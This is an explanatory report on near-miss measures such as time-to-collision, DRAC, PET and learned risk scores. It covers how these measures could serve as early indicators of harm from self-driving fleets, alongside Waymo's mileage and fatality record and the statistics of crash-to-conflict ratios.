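# Time-to-collision and other near-miss measures as early indicators of harm from self-driving fleets

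## Why crash counts are slow and what near misses offer instead

Traffic engineers have long judged how dangerous a road is by counting its crashes. Crashes are rare, so since the late 1960s some engineers have also studied near misses, in which two road users almost collide. They use a record of the road users' movements to work out how close the two came to colliding. The best-known measure is time-to-collision (TTC), the number of seconds until two road users collide if both keep their present speed and course. Engineers call a number like this a surrogate safety measure because it stands in for crash risk. They developed the method by studying human drivers, and how well it works for self-driving cars is still an open question.

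An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city. Driver-assistance features that need a person to keep watching the road are not ADSs. A self-driving car is a car that an ADS drives, and a self-driving fleet is a group of these cars under one operator. The cars in a fleet normally run the same software, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them.

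The largest US fleet belongs to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, which sells rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, put it at about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, with a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, gave a slightly higher range, 4,000 to 4,500, across 15 metropolitan areas. In California alone Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in September, as Hubbard reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Tesla and Amazon's Zoox run rival services in the US, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run fleets in China. Much less is public about how far the rivals drive. The researchers behind IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* could calculate a crash rate only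 for Waymo, because they had mileage for no other company. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund.)

Suppose a car is turning right across a cycle lane while a cyclist comes up alongside. The trajectory of each is its recorded position, speed and heading over time. The situation is a conflict if the two would collide unless one changed speed or course. The car brakes, which is an evasive action, and the cyclist rides on. A near miss is a conflict that ends without contact but passes a stated severity threshold, such as a TTC below some number of seconds, so this conflict is a near miss only if it passed that threshold.

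Crash counts are lagging indicators because they measure harm that has already occurred. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) describes the delay at an ordinary intersection, where a crash has to happen, be reported and be mapped before it can guide any repair. Misjudged gaps or hidden crossings can persist for years before they cause enough crashes to show up in the statistics. A leading indicator changes before the harm occurs. Near misses may be one, but only if a rise in near misses comes before a rise in injuries.

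### How many miles a death rate takes

In 2023 about 1.26 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. Suppose a fleet has driven $m$ miles without a death. How large must $m$ be before anyone can be 95% confident that the fleet's true rate is below some value $\lambda$, in deaths per mile? If deaths arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in $m$ miles is $e^{-\lambda m}$. The clean record has to be something that a fleet with rate $\lambda$ would achieve at most 5% of the time:

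$$e^{-\lambda m} = 0.05$$

$$\lambda m = \ln 20 \approx 3, \quad \text{so} \quad m \approx 3/\lambda$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The fleet must drive enough miles that three deaths would be expected at the benchmark rate, and have none. With $\lambda$ at 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes about 238 million miles.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using the 2013 rate of 1.09, they got 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate to within 20% of its true value would have taken 8.8 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe through test driving alone before selling them, and would need other methods.

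This was plainly right at the scale of 2016. But through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million of what it calls rider-only miles, with no human driver in the car, counting only Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It was by then driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it could add another 238 million, a number that looked absurd ten years ago, in about fourteen months.

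Even so, Waymo reports no separate result for deaths, on the ground that its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant one. Part of the difficulty is that the rule of three allows no deaths at all. Each death in the record raises the bar, and the same Poisson arithmetic shows by how much:

| Deaths in the record | Miles needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.26 per 100 million |
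|---|---|
| 0 | 238 million |
| 1 | 377 million |
| 2 | 500 million |
| 3 | 615 million |

### The deaths on record, and who caused them

At least three people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into vehicles that were waiting at a traffic light, an empty Waymo among them. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists this as the first fatal crash involving a self-driving car with nobody inside. (The better-known death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, happened with a safety driver at the wheel.)

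The second death also happened in Tempe, in September 2025. A Waymo car was going 8 miles per hour and slowing to turn into a parking lot while a pedestrian crossed the entrance, according to the company's federal filing, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. A motorcyclist ran into the back of the car. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the rider and drove off, by the company's account in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025).

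The third death happened in Dallas in August 2026. Police said a driver hit a man crossing outside a crosswalk and the impact pushed him into an oncoming Waymo (FOX 4, *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*). Alvarez (2026) wrote in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that the Waymo was empty and had slowed down. Axios, citing Forbes, reported that police held no one at fault.

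This list is consistent with an official count. Across all self-driving operators, companies had reported two deaths and 218 injury crashes to federal regulators since 2021, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), which legislative staff prepared two months before the Dallas crash.

The Dallas death falls outside the 271.3 million miles, by both date and city, which leaves two deaths within them. The best estimate is therefore 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles, with a 95% upper limit of about 2.3. On this record, the fleet could be much safer than the national average or nearly twice as deadly. Even this comparison is rough, because the national figure includes freeways and rural roads, and Waymo itself advises against using a national average because crash rates differ so much from place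 to place. The units also differ. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet's record counts every crash that one of its cars was in, so it should be compared with the human rate per driver, which is higher than a simple count of crashes or deaths per mile.

In none of the three accounts did the Waymo start the chain of events. Waymo's statistics count crashes its cars were involved in, regardless of who caused them, because fault is a legal determination. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reached the conclusion in its title using crashes through June 2025. If crashes that other people caused are removed from Waymo's count, the same kind of crash has to be removed from the human benchmark. Waymo's count would fall to zero and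 its mileage would clear the 238 million mark, but if, say, half of the benchmark deaths were also removed, the fleet would have to beat 0.63 deaths per 100 million miles, which takes 476 million miles without a death.

Counting crashes in which the self-driving car was not at fault can also be useful, because a car that brakes oddly may get hit from behind more often without ever being legally at fault. But including these crashes adds noise, since we can learn very little about whether the fleet's software is getting better or worse from a handful of deaths caused by speeding or fleeing drivers.

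That last question matters most for monitoring a fleet, and death counts are least useful for answering it. Most of Waymo's safety research pools all its driverless miles to date, across many software versions, because smaller samples have less statistical power. At the national rate, 20 million miles driven by a new version would result in an average of 0.25 deaths. Even at twice that rate, there would be a 60% chance of no deaths over that distance.

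Smaller operators would need even longer to accumulate enough miles. Companies testing in California together logged 4.2 million miles with no driver in the year to November 2025, according to the California State Assembly. At that pace, they would take 57 years to reach 238 million miles. Counting injuries helps somewhat because they are far more common than deaths. But Axios reported that IIHS still thinks current data collection isn't good enough for continuous safety monitoring, even though its own study found that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers.

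### Where the near-miss idea came from

Road engineers had met the same problem at single intersections, which may go years between serious crashes. In the late 1960s S. R. Perkins and J. I. Harris, of the General Motors research laboratories, sent observers to intersections to count conflicts, which they recognised by brake lights and sudden lane changes. By later accounts, GM wanted to learn whether its cars behaved differently in traffic from other makes, so the first conflict study compared kinds of vehicle, a little like the problem with self-driving fleets today. Highway agencies soon adopted the technique to compare intersections instead.

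Brake lights are a crude sign of danger, because cautious drivers brake early for very little and drivers who haven't noticed the other car don't brake at all. In 1972 J. C. Hayward proposed what he called a scale of danger, with time-to-collision as the measure. Analysts could measure it from film for every encounter, whether or not anyone had braked, and near misses became the encounters with the lowest values.

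Christer Hydén, at Lund University in Sweden, developed the Swedish traffic conflict technique, the most influential version for field use, and described it in his 1987 doctoral thesis. A trained observer estimates a road user's speed and distance from the potential collision point when evasive action begins. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the time left before the collision. Hydén treated a conflict as serious when this time was short for the speed involved, since a fast car needs longer to stop.

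He also drew traffic as a pyramid, a picture researchers still use to organise the field. At the base are the many encounters in which nothing happens. Above them are slight conflicts, then serious conflicts, then crashes, with deaths at the tip. The pyramid is older than traffic research. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, wrote that for each major injury in a factory there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury.

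The pyramid is useful for prediction only if the ratios between its layers are stable. The crash-to-conflict ratio is the share of conflicts of a given kind that end in a crash. If that ratio and the share of those crashes that are fatal both stay constant, a fifth fewer such conflicts means a fifth fewer deaths from them, and researchers can estimate the reduction without waiting to count deaths.

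Counting near misses would reveal changes much faster than counting deaths. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week at the national death rate would expect about one death every twenty weeks. Suppose the same fleet had a near miss every 10,000 miles (an invented figure, for scale). It would then have about 400 a week, with random variation of about 20 either way, so a rise of one fifth, or 80, would be noticeable within a week.

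Reports on self-driving cars show the pyramid's shape. Of the 218 injury crashes that the California State Assembly counted, 183 were minor and seven were serious. Almost any collection of accidents has this shape, so it is not evidence that the ratios are the same for human drivers and self-driving cars. The ratios may differ, since roughly one injury crash in 18 involves a serious injury or a death in the human benchmark that Waymo uses, compared with about one in 60 for Waymo's own cars. Waymo's figure is based on only three serious crashes, so it could easily change, and it covers only the upper layers of the pyramid, where contact has already occurred.

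Less severe events may also differ between human and software drivers. A typical human near miss begins when the driver looks back at the road too late and ends with hard braking. Software doesn't look away, so it may have few near misses of this kind. But it may fail to recognise an object at all, in which case it won't brake, and a crash may happen without a run of near misses beforehand. It may also brake hard for something harmless, which adds to a count of braking events even though no collision was close. It is an open question whether a rise or fall in near misses still predicts a rise or fall in deaths and serious injuries when the driver is software.

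## How near misses are measured from recorded paths

A near-miss count begins with sensor data, usually video. Software finds the road users in each frame, links these detections into trajectories and predicts where each road user is heading. It then computes a measure such as TTC for every pair of road users at each instant. The analyst keeps the most dangerous value from the whole encounter and counts the encounter as a near miss if that value passes a threshold. Every step involves a choice, and different choices can produce very different counts from the same video.

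### From video to trajectories

Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2025), in *How Good Are Deep Learning Methods for Automated Road Safety Analysis*, checked how much error enters TTC values before anyone chooses a threshold. They compared TTC values from automatic tracking with those from annotated tracks in KITTI, a public set of street videos filmed from a moving car at ten frames per second. The annotations give the positions of the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in view.

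The software put a three-dimensional box around each road user and projected it onto the ground as a rectangle. For every pair of road users in view at the same time, it moved both rectangles forward at constant velocity, up to ten seconds ahead. The TTC was the time until they first overlapped.

The team tried three tracking systems, two with a single camera and one with a stereo pair. All three found too many interactions and underestimated TTC, which made the traffic look more dangerous than it was. One cause was that a tracker would sometimes join two similar-looking road users into one trajectory, even with more than 40 frames between them. Filling in the missing positions then created a road user who had never existed. To address this, the team split any trajectory that had a gap of more than ten frames.

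Stationary vehicles caused trouble too, because their measured positions are never perfectly still. Suppose the measured position of a parked car shifts by 10 cm between two frames. At ten frames per second that is an apparent speed of 1 m/s, and if the shift is towards a car waiting 2 m away, the pair seems to have a TTC of 2 seconds. Liu and colleagues froze any road user whose first and last positions were less than 2 m apart in each direction. (This would also freeze a pedestrian who takes one step off the kerb.)

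These trackers are several years old and used only cameras, so a current robotaxi with lidar should do better. But its operator still has to show that it does, because the fleet's own sensors can make the same kind of error.

### Time-to-collision and the braking needed

For a follower at speed $v_F$ behind a leader at speed $v_L$, with a bumper-to-bumper gap $s$, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed:

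$$\text{TTC} = \frac{s}{v_F - v_L} \quad \text{if } v_F > v_L$$

If the follower is no faster than the leader, the gap never closes and the TTC is infinite. When a follower is driving at 15 m/s (about 34 mph), 20 m behind a leader driving at 10 m/s, the gap closes at 5 m/s, so the TTC is 4 seconds.

The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the constant braking that the follower needs to avoid hitting the leader, if the leader keeps its speed. The follower has to lose its closing speed $\Delta v = v_F - v_L$ before it uses up the gap. Braking at a constant rate $d$, it uses up $\Delta v^2/(2d)$ of the gap in doing so. Setting this equal to $s$ gives

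$$\text{DRAC} = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2s}$$

In the example, that is 25/40, or 0.625 m/s², which is very gentle, since a car can brake at 7 or 8 m/s² on a dry road. *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2021) and some other papers omit the 2 from the formula, which doubles every value, so a DRAC threshold is hard to interpret without its formula.

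Dividing one formula by the other shows that DRAC equals $\Delta v / (2\,\text{TTC})$. At any given TTC, therefore, the braking needed rises with the closing speed. Two situations with the same TTC can be nothing alike:

| Gap | Closing speed | TTC | DRAC | Speed change for each car in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 m/s | 1.5 s | 0.67 m/s² | 1 m/s |
| 45 m | 30 m/s | 1.5 s | 10 m/s² | 15 m/s |

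A 3 m gap closing at 2 m/s is what happens when a car rolls up to the back of a queue, and the driver barely needs to brake. A 45 m gap closing at 30 m/s could be a car approaching stopped traffic on a freeway. Stopping in time would require braking at 10 m/s², which few ordinary cars can do, so the driver would probably have to steer out of the way.

The last column is a severity term, which traffic engineers call delta-V. If two vehicles with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ collide at closing speed $\Delta v$ and move off together, the speed of the vehicle with mass $m_1$ changes by

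$$\Delta V_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\,\Delta v$$

The table assumes equal masses and no braking before the impact. *Comparative assessment of safety indicators for vehicle trajectories on the highway* (Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) includes delta-V among the factors that make a collision worse. Delta-V has to be calculated for the more vulnerable party. When an 1,800 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian takes about 96% of the speed change and the car's occupants hardly feel it. TTC doesn't measure severity, because its minimum is zero in every collision, whether one bumper nudges another or a car hits something at 70 mph.

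TTC also ignores acceleration. Modified TTC includes it by solving

$$s = \Delta v\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a\,t^2$$

for the smallest positive $t$, where $\Delta a$ is the follower's acceleration minus the leader's. Suppose that the leader in the first example is already braking at 2 m/s² and the follower has not reacted. Then $20 = 5t + t^2$, and the time left is about 2.6 seconds, compared with 4 seconds by the standard formula. Modified TTC can also pick up a leader that brakes while both cars are still at the same speed, when ordinary TTC does not exist.

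An encounter lasts several seconds, so the analyst has to reduce a series of TTC values to one number, usually the minimum. Suppose the leader keeps its speed and the follower starts braking at 2 m/s² after 1.5 seconds. By then the gap has shrunk to 12.5 m and the TTC to 2.5 seconds, its minimum. The cars are 6.25 m apart at their closest.

Another choice is time-exposed TTC, which Minderhoud and Bovy introduced in 2001. It adds up the time for which TTC stays below a threshold $\text{TTC}^*$:

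$$\text{TET} = \sum_k \Delta t \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{TTC}_k < \text{TTC}^*]$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the interval between measurements, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 3 seconds, the follower in the example is exposed for about 1.7 seconds. A driver whose time-to-collision stayed just below 3 seconds for half a minute would have a safer minimum but a much longer exposure.

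### Crossing and sideswipe paths

The formulas so far assume that one vehicle is behind the other in the same lane. For a sideswipe, the analyst has to follow the gap in two directions. Let $x$ be the lengthwise distance between the two front bumpers and $y$ the sideways distance between the centre lines of two cars of length $l$ and width $w$, both pointing the same way. The closing speeds are $\Delta v_x$ and $\Delta v_y$. Then

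$$t_x = \frac{x - l}{\Delta v_x}, \quad \text{which counts only if } |y - \Delta v_y t_x| < w$$

$$t_y = \frac{y - w}{\Delta v_y}, \quad \text{which counts only if } |x - \Delta v_x t_y| < l$$

Two-dimensional time-to-collision (TTC) is based on the times at which two cars would draw level in each of two directions. A time counts only if the cars would also overlap in the other direction at that moment, and the TTC is the smaller of the times that count.

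Suppose two cars, each 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, are in neighbouring lanes, with their front bumpers 6 m apart lengthwise and their centre lines 3.5 m apart. The rear car gains 3 m/s on the other while drifting towards it at 1 m/s. The lengthwise gap of 1.5 m closes in half a second, but the centre lines are then still 3 m apart, so the cars don't touch. The sideways gap of 1.7 m closes in 1.7 seconds. The front bumpers are then 0.9 m apart lengthwise, less than a car's length, so the cars collide and the TTC is 1.7 seconds.

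The assumption that both vehicles point the same way matters, at least for long vehicles. In *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025) simulated 30 collisions in which a truck with a trailer cut in front of a car. The existing two-dimensional formula identified 7 of the 15 sideswipes. A new version that allowed for different headings and for the angle between truck and trailer identified 14. The test was small, but it applied both formulas to the same trajectories.

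At a junction, what matters is the patch of road that both paths cross. If the prediction puts both road users in the patch at once, they are on a collision course and have a TTC. If one leaves before the other arrives, there is no TTC, however narrow the margin. Post-encroachment time (PET) measures that margin:

$$\text{PET} = t_{\text{second arrives}} - t_{\text{first leaves}}$$

Suppose a cyclist riding at 5 m/s has 9 m to go before clearing the patch of road where their path crosses a car's, and the car, turning at 6 m/s, is 18 m away from it. The cyclist leaves the patch after 1.8 seconds and the car arrives after 3, so the post-encroachment time (PET) is 1.2 seconds. At those speeds the two are not on a collision course, but if the car were 7.2 m closer, it would reach the patch just as the cyclist was leaving.

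Analysts normally calculate post-encroachment time (PET) from recorded times, so it needs no prediction. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues instead predicted it by assuming constant speed and updated it at every time step, which lets an analyst follow the margin as it shrinks. But if a driver brakes hard, stops short of a cyclist and waits a few seconds before moving on, the observed PET will be long and the encounter will look harmless.

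### Proximity and evasion

TTC and PET are proximity measures, which show how close in time two road users came to colliding. DRAC and hard-braking events are evasion measures, which describe the effort of avoiding a collision. DRAC is the braking a driver needed to avoid one, while a hard-braking event records the braking that took place.

In the earlier car-following example, the follower started braking at 2 m/s² when the TTC was 2.5 seconds. Had it braked at 6 m/s² instead, the minimum TTC would still have been 2.5 seconds and the highest DRAC would still have been 1 m/s², because both occurred at the moment braking began. But only the braking at 6 m/s² would count as a hard-braking event under a threshold of 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²), the guide figure for rapid braking in the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, a US project that recorded ordinary people driving.

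Hard braking is the easiest of these to record because it takes one accelerometer and no tracking of other road users. Antonsson (2024), in *A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic*, objects that an accelerometer can't detect surrounding traffic, so it records braking without showing whether anyone was in danger. The brake lights that the first conflict observers counted had the same limitation. Antonsson's company, Streetscope, has a rival measure to promote, but the objection seems right. Proximity measures also produce false alarms. Antonsson quotes the traffic researcher van der Horst, who found that "not all conflicts with a low TTCmin are regarded as severe".

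Some evasion measures account for steering as well as braking. In *The Influence of Motion Prediction Methods on Surrogate Safety Measures*, Mohamed and Saunier (2013) drew 100 random evasive actions for each of two road users, with varying amounts of braking, accelerating and steering. They then calculated the share of combinations that still ended in a collision. Two encounters with the same TTC can differ widely on this measure, such as when one driver has an empty lane to swerve into and the other is next to a wall.

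Human drivers usually brake when they notice a close call, so close calls and hard braking tend to occur together. But if self-driving software failed to detect a person and didn't brake, time-to-collision (TTC) would fall and the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) would rise without a hard-braking event. Calculating either measure would require a record of the person.

### How the assumed motion changes the count

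A near miss ends without contact, so calculating its time-to-collision (TTC) requires an assumption about how the road users would have moved without evasive action. Their recorded paths can't replace that assumption because they already include the evasive action. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,630 simulated driving clips without a collision. TTC calculated along the recorded paths had practically no correlation (0.006) with how hard the road users braked or swerved, while TTC calculated by projecting their motion forward had a correlation of 0.27.

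Constant velocity is the standard assumption, and few researchers justify it. Mohamed and Saunier compared it with three alternatives on video of 82 collisions and 213 conflicts. The first added small random changes in speed and direction, the second started the prediction from many points on each vehicle instead of only its centre, and the third matched each vehicle to typical paths through the same location. As the researchers had expected, constant velocity gave a TTC at the fewest instants. Using many points or typical paths usually gave a TTC at the most instants, and also gave the lowest values. This makes sense for a car in a bend, because constant velocity predicts that the car will go straight on into the kerb, and an analyst could miss the vehicle it is about to meet around the corner.

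Other measures build in a more pessimistic future. The potential index for collision with urgent deceleration (PICUD) assumes that the leader brakes to a stop and that the follower does the same after a reaction time $\Delta t$. It gives the distance left between them, and a negative value means a crash:

$$\text{PICUD} = \frac{v_L^2 - v_F^2}{2\alpha} + s - v_F\,\Delta t$$

Here $\alpha$ is the braking rate of both vehicles. Two cars 5 m apart on a freeway, both driving at 30 m/s, have no TTC and a DRAC of zero because the gap isn't closing. With a reaction time of one second, their PICUD is −25 m. Anyone who counts near misses by TTC alone will therefore miss tailgating until the leader slows down.

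In *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues test which assumptions hold up, using a check that doesn't depend on any measure. The team came from the University of Michigan and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They replay a recorded trip and, at each moment, check whether the car under test could have taken any path that avoided the other vehicle, given what that vehicle went on to do. If no such path existed, a collision was already unavoidable, and a good measure should have raised an alarm by then.

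The study compared three measures, each with its own assumptions. Time-to-collision (TTC) raises an alarm when it falls below 1 second. The PEGASUS Criticality Metric (PCM) assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed and heading while the car takes the best evasive action, and raises an alarm if that action needs more than 8 m/s². The Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric (MPrISM) assumes that the other vehicle tries to cause a crash while the car does its best to escape, and raises an alarm if they would still collide within a second.

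| Simulated scenario | Outcome | TTC | PCM | MPrISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car overtakes a vehicle in the next lane | No crash | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |
| Another vehicle cuts in front of the car | Crash | Missed | Missed | Alarm in time |
| Both move into the same lane | Crash | Missed | Missed | Missed |

These results follow from each measure's assumptions. MPrISM assumed that the overtaken vehicle would swerve into the car, which it didn't do. The same worst-case assumption was correct when another vehicle cut in aggressively. TTC missed that crash because the vehicles were in different lanes, and it missed the last crash because the vehicle ahead was faster. MPrISM also missed the last crash, because it represents each vehicle as a circle and the vehicles' corners had already met while the circles were still apart. Larger circles would catch this crash but would add false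 alarms elsewhere.

Three simulated scenarios are too few to rank the measures, but a fleet operator could run the same comparison on its recordings of a very large number of real trips. The check also assumes that the other vehicle would have done the same thing whatever the car did.

### Thresholds and speed errors

The car-following encounter with a minimum TTC of 2.5 seconds counts as a near miss with a 3-second threshold but as ordinary driving with a 2-second one. Published thresholds vary more than this. Lu and colleagues describe 1.5 to 3 seconds as common but arrived at 4.5 seconds themselves, while Yan and colleagues used 1 second.

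To set the thresholds, the researchers tested six measures on 85 rear-end events from the 100-Car study, 84 near misses and one crash. A clustering algorithm sorted the events by how the drivers had braked, labelling 28 as high-risk and 57 as lower-risk. The researchers then set each measure's threshold so that it would catch all 28 high-risk events. This required a threshold of 4.5 seconds for TTC and only 0.35 m/s² for DRAC, using the formula without the 2. The DRAC threshold was so low because of one event in which both cars were going fast at almost the same speed, which also raised the TTC threshold.

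Thresholds this loose catch almost everything. TTC flagged 50 of the 57 lower-risk events as well, so only 36% of its flags were correct. Flagging all 85 events without measuring anything would have been correct 33% of the time. None of the six measures did better than 36%. The results for four of them were:

| Measure | Lower-risk events flagged, of 57 | Average time from first flag to end of event | Average change in accuracy score from speed errors | Computing time |
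|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 50 | 5.2 s | 0.019 | 0.23 ms |
| DRAC | 52 | 8.8 s | 0.016 | 0.60 ms |
| PICUD | 55 | 14.0 s | 0.008 | 25 ms |
| S-PDRF | 50 | 6.7 s | 0.004 | 3,226 ms |

The single-step probabilistic driving risk field (S-PDRF) predicts a range of possible positions for the other vehicle and calculates the probability of a collision. The accuracy measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of high-risk events caught. PICUD flagged all but two of the events, which makes its long warning time less impressive.

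TTC may still be useful. The lower-risk events in the study were also near misses, so the measures had to separate bad near misses from milder ones, which is harder than separating near misses from normal driving. The labels are a bigger concern for self-driving cars because they were based on how people braked, so the study judged every measure by its agreement with human evasion. With only one crash in the data, the study could not test whether any measure predicts crashes.

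Lu and colleagues also added random errors to the measured closing speed, averaging up to 1 m/s in either direction. The accuracy score changed only slightly, probably because the loose thresholds were flagging nearly every event anyway. With a stricter threshold, an error of that size can easily decide whether an event counts. For the 20 m gap closing at 5 m/s, an error of up to 1 m/s either way moves the TTC from 4 seconds to anything between 3.3 and 5, and DRAC from 0.625 to between 0.4 and 0.9 m/s². For the 3 m gap closing at 2 m/s, the TTC could be anywhere from 1 to 3 seconds. For the 45 m gap closing at 30 m/s, it would only range from 1.45 to 1.55 seconds. So speed errors mostly affect slow encounters, which are common in city traffic and rarely deadly for people in cars.

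These errors don't cancel out over an encounter, because the analyst keeps only the lowest value from any frame. Noisier trajectories therefore produce higher near-miss counts. A fleet's count could fall after a sensor upgrade even if its driving hasn't changed.

In *Comparison of Various Time-to-Collision Prediction and Aggregation Methods for Surrogate Safety Analysis*, St-Aubin, Saunier and Miranda-Moreno (2015) recommended using the 15th percentile of the TTC values in an encounter instead of the minimum. Three seconds of video at ten frames per second gives 30 values. An error in one frame can set the minimum, but it hardly affects the 15th percentile. However, the 15th percentile also misses real danger that lasts only two or three frames.

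Acceleration is even harder to measure, which is the main argument against modified TTC. Behera and colleagues estimated it from changes in speed, and the result was so noisy that they averaged it over ten readings. This delayed the signal by about a quarter of a second. The delay made little difference in their simulation, where the vehicles accelerated steadily, but it would use up a sixth of the time available in a real encounter with a TTC of 1.5 seconds.

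### Measures learned from data

A TTC of 1.5 seconds is routine in a slow queue but alarming on a freeway, so any fixed threshold will be wrong in some traffic conditions. Several recent measures use data to estimate what is normal in each situation.

The Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM), from Delft University of Technology, learns from recordings of everyday driving how much space road users usually keep in given conditions, and treats unusually small spacing as a sign of risk. It needs no examples of crashes. Its developers tested it on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes. Even a basic version that used only the vehicles' motion at each instant scored 0.9 out of 1 for separating danger from safety (the area under the precision-recall curve), and gave a median of 2.6 seconds to prevent the collision.

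Luo and colleagues then ran GSSM, without retraining it, on a set of simulated accidents called DeepAccident, where it scored 0.226 on the same kind of scale. About one clip in five contains a collision, so random guessing would score about 0.2. This was a harsh test because GSSM had learned from real roads, and the simulated crashes may look nothing like them. Still, the result suggests that operators should test a learned measure on a new kind of traffic before trusting it there.

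The near-miss measure FutureRisk starts with a physical formula for how much time a driver needs to stay safe. The formula adds a reaction time, the time it takes to brake away the closing speed and a small allowance for uncertainty. A neural network can adjust this estimate, but never to less than half or more than double. Another part of the network estimates the time until a critical event, defined as a collision or as braking and swerving in the most severe 5% for that kind of encounter. FutureRisk combines the two time estimates into a score between 0 and 1, with a further limited correction.

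It did better than the alternatives on DeepAccident. The ranking score below is the probability that a randomly chosen clip with a collision gets a higher risk value than a randomly chosen clip without one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Measure | Ranking score | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| FutureRisk | 0.793 | 0.490 |
| TTC, projected forward in two dimensions | 0.685 | 0.425 |
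| PET | 0.667 | 0.303 |
| GSSM, without retraining | 0.567 | 0.226 |

FutureRisk had an advantage because it had trained on 4,967 other clips from the same set. It also scores each clip after the event, with the whole four-second recording available, so its ranking score of 0.793 is respectable but not remarkable. Plain TTC, which involves no training, improved on guessing by more than half as much as FutureRisk did.

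A learned score can avoid the sudden jumps caused by a yes-or-no test for overlap. Luo and colleagues took one collision and shifted the car's path sideways in small steps. A TTC score based on the recorded paths dropped from 1 to 0 between two paths 2 cm apart, while the learned score, FutureRisk, never changed by more than 0.019 between steps. Using a learned score would make a fleet's near-miss count less sensitive to small errors in position.

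Luo and colleagues also retrained FutureRisk without data on when critical events occurred. It became slightly better at ranking collisions, with a score of 0.821. But among clips without a collision, the correlation between its risk values and the severity of braking and swerving fell from 0.28 to 0.08. So even within one data set, the version that best recognised collisions was poor at recognising hard braking and swerving.

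## The statistics that turn near misses into crash estimates

Estimating crashes from near misses requires an assumption about how the two are related. The simplest is that a fixed share of conflicts end in a crash. With extreme value theory, analysts instead fit a curve to the worst near misses and extend it to the point of contact. They can also use causal models to estimate whether each near miss would have been a crash if somebody had braked later or less hard.

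### A fixed crash-to-conflict ratio

Ezra Hauer, a Canadian road safety researcher, treated conflicts as opportunities for a crash. In 1982 he argued that

$$\text{expected crashes} = \text{number of conflicts} \times \text{crash-to-conflict ratio}$$

If one conflict in 10,000 ends in a crash, 50,000 conflicts a year mean five crashes a year. This estimate works only if we know the ratio and it stays the same from one place or year to the next. Hauer and Per Gårder stated both conditions in 1986, according to Davis, Hourdos and Xiong in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*.

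Estimating the ratio of crashes to near misses requires crash data. In 1984, users of the Swedish technique put it at very roughly one crash per 100,000 serious conflicts, defined as those with a TTC below 1.5 seconds. Estimating any such ratio to within 20% takes about 100 crashes, because the random variation in a count is about its square root. At one crash per 100,000 serious conflicts, researchers would have to observe 10 million of them. The method is meant to avoid waiting for crashes, but researchers still have to wait for enough of them to estimate the ratio, and do so again whenever it may have changed.

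The ratio of crashes to conflicts depends partly on the mix of conflicts. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 serious conflicts a year, of which one in 1,000 ends in a crash, and 99,000 slight ones, of which one in 100,000 does, for an expected total of about two crashes a year. Then a software update halves the slight conflicts and doubles the serious ones. Total conflicts fall from 100,000 to 51,500, so the old ratio would give an estimate of about one crash a year, but the expected number actually rises to about 2.5.

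Sorting conflicts by severity helps only if each grade has its own stable ratio of crashes to conflicts. Songchitruksa and Tarko, in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, see no basis for assuming one ratio for all similar intersections, since hardly any two have the same traffic. The severity pyramid, in which mild encounters are the most common, may also be the wrong shape. Borsos, Farah and colleagues (2020), in *Are collision and crossing course surrogate safety indicators transferable?*, report that Åse Svensson studied conflicts between pedestrians and vehicles in 1998 and proposed a diamond instead, with most encounters at a site moderately severe and few mild. A ratio taken from such a site would be badly wrong at one where most encounters are mild.

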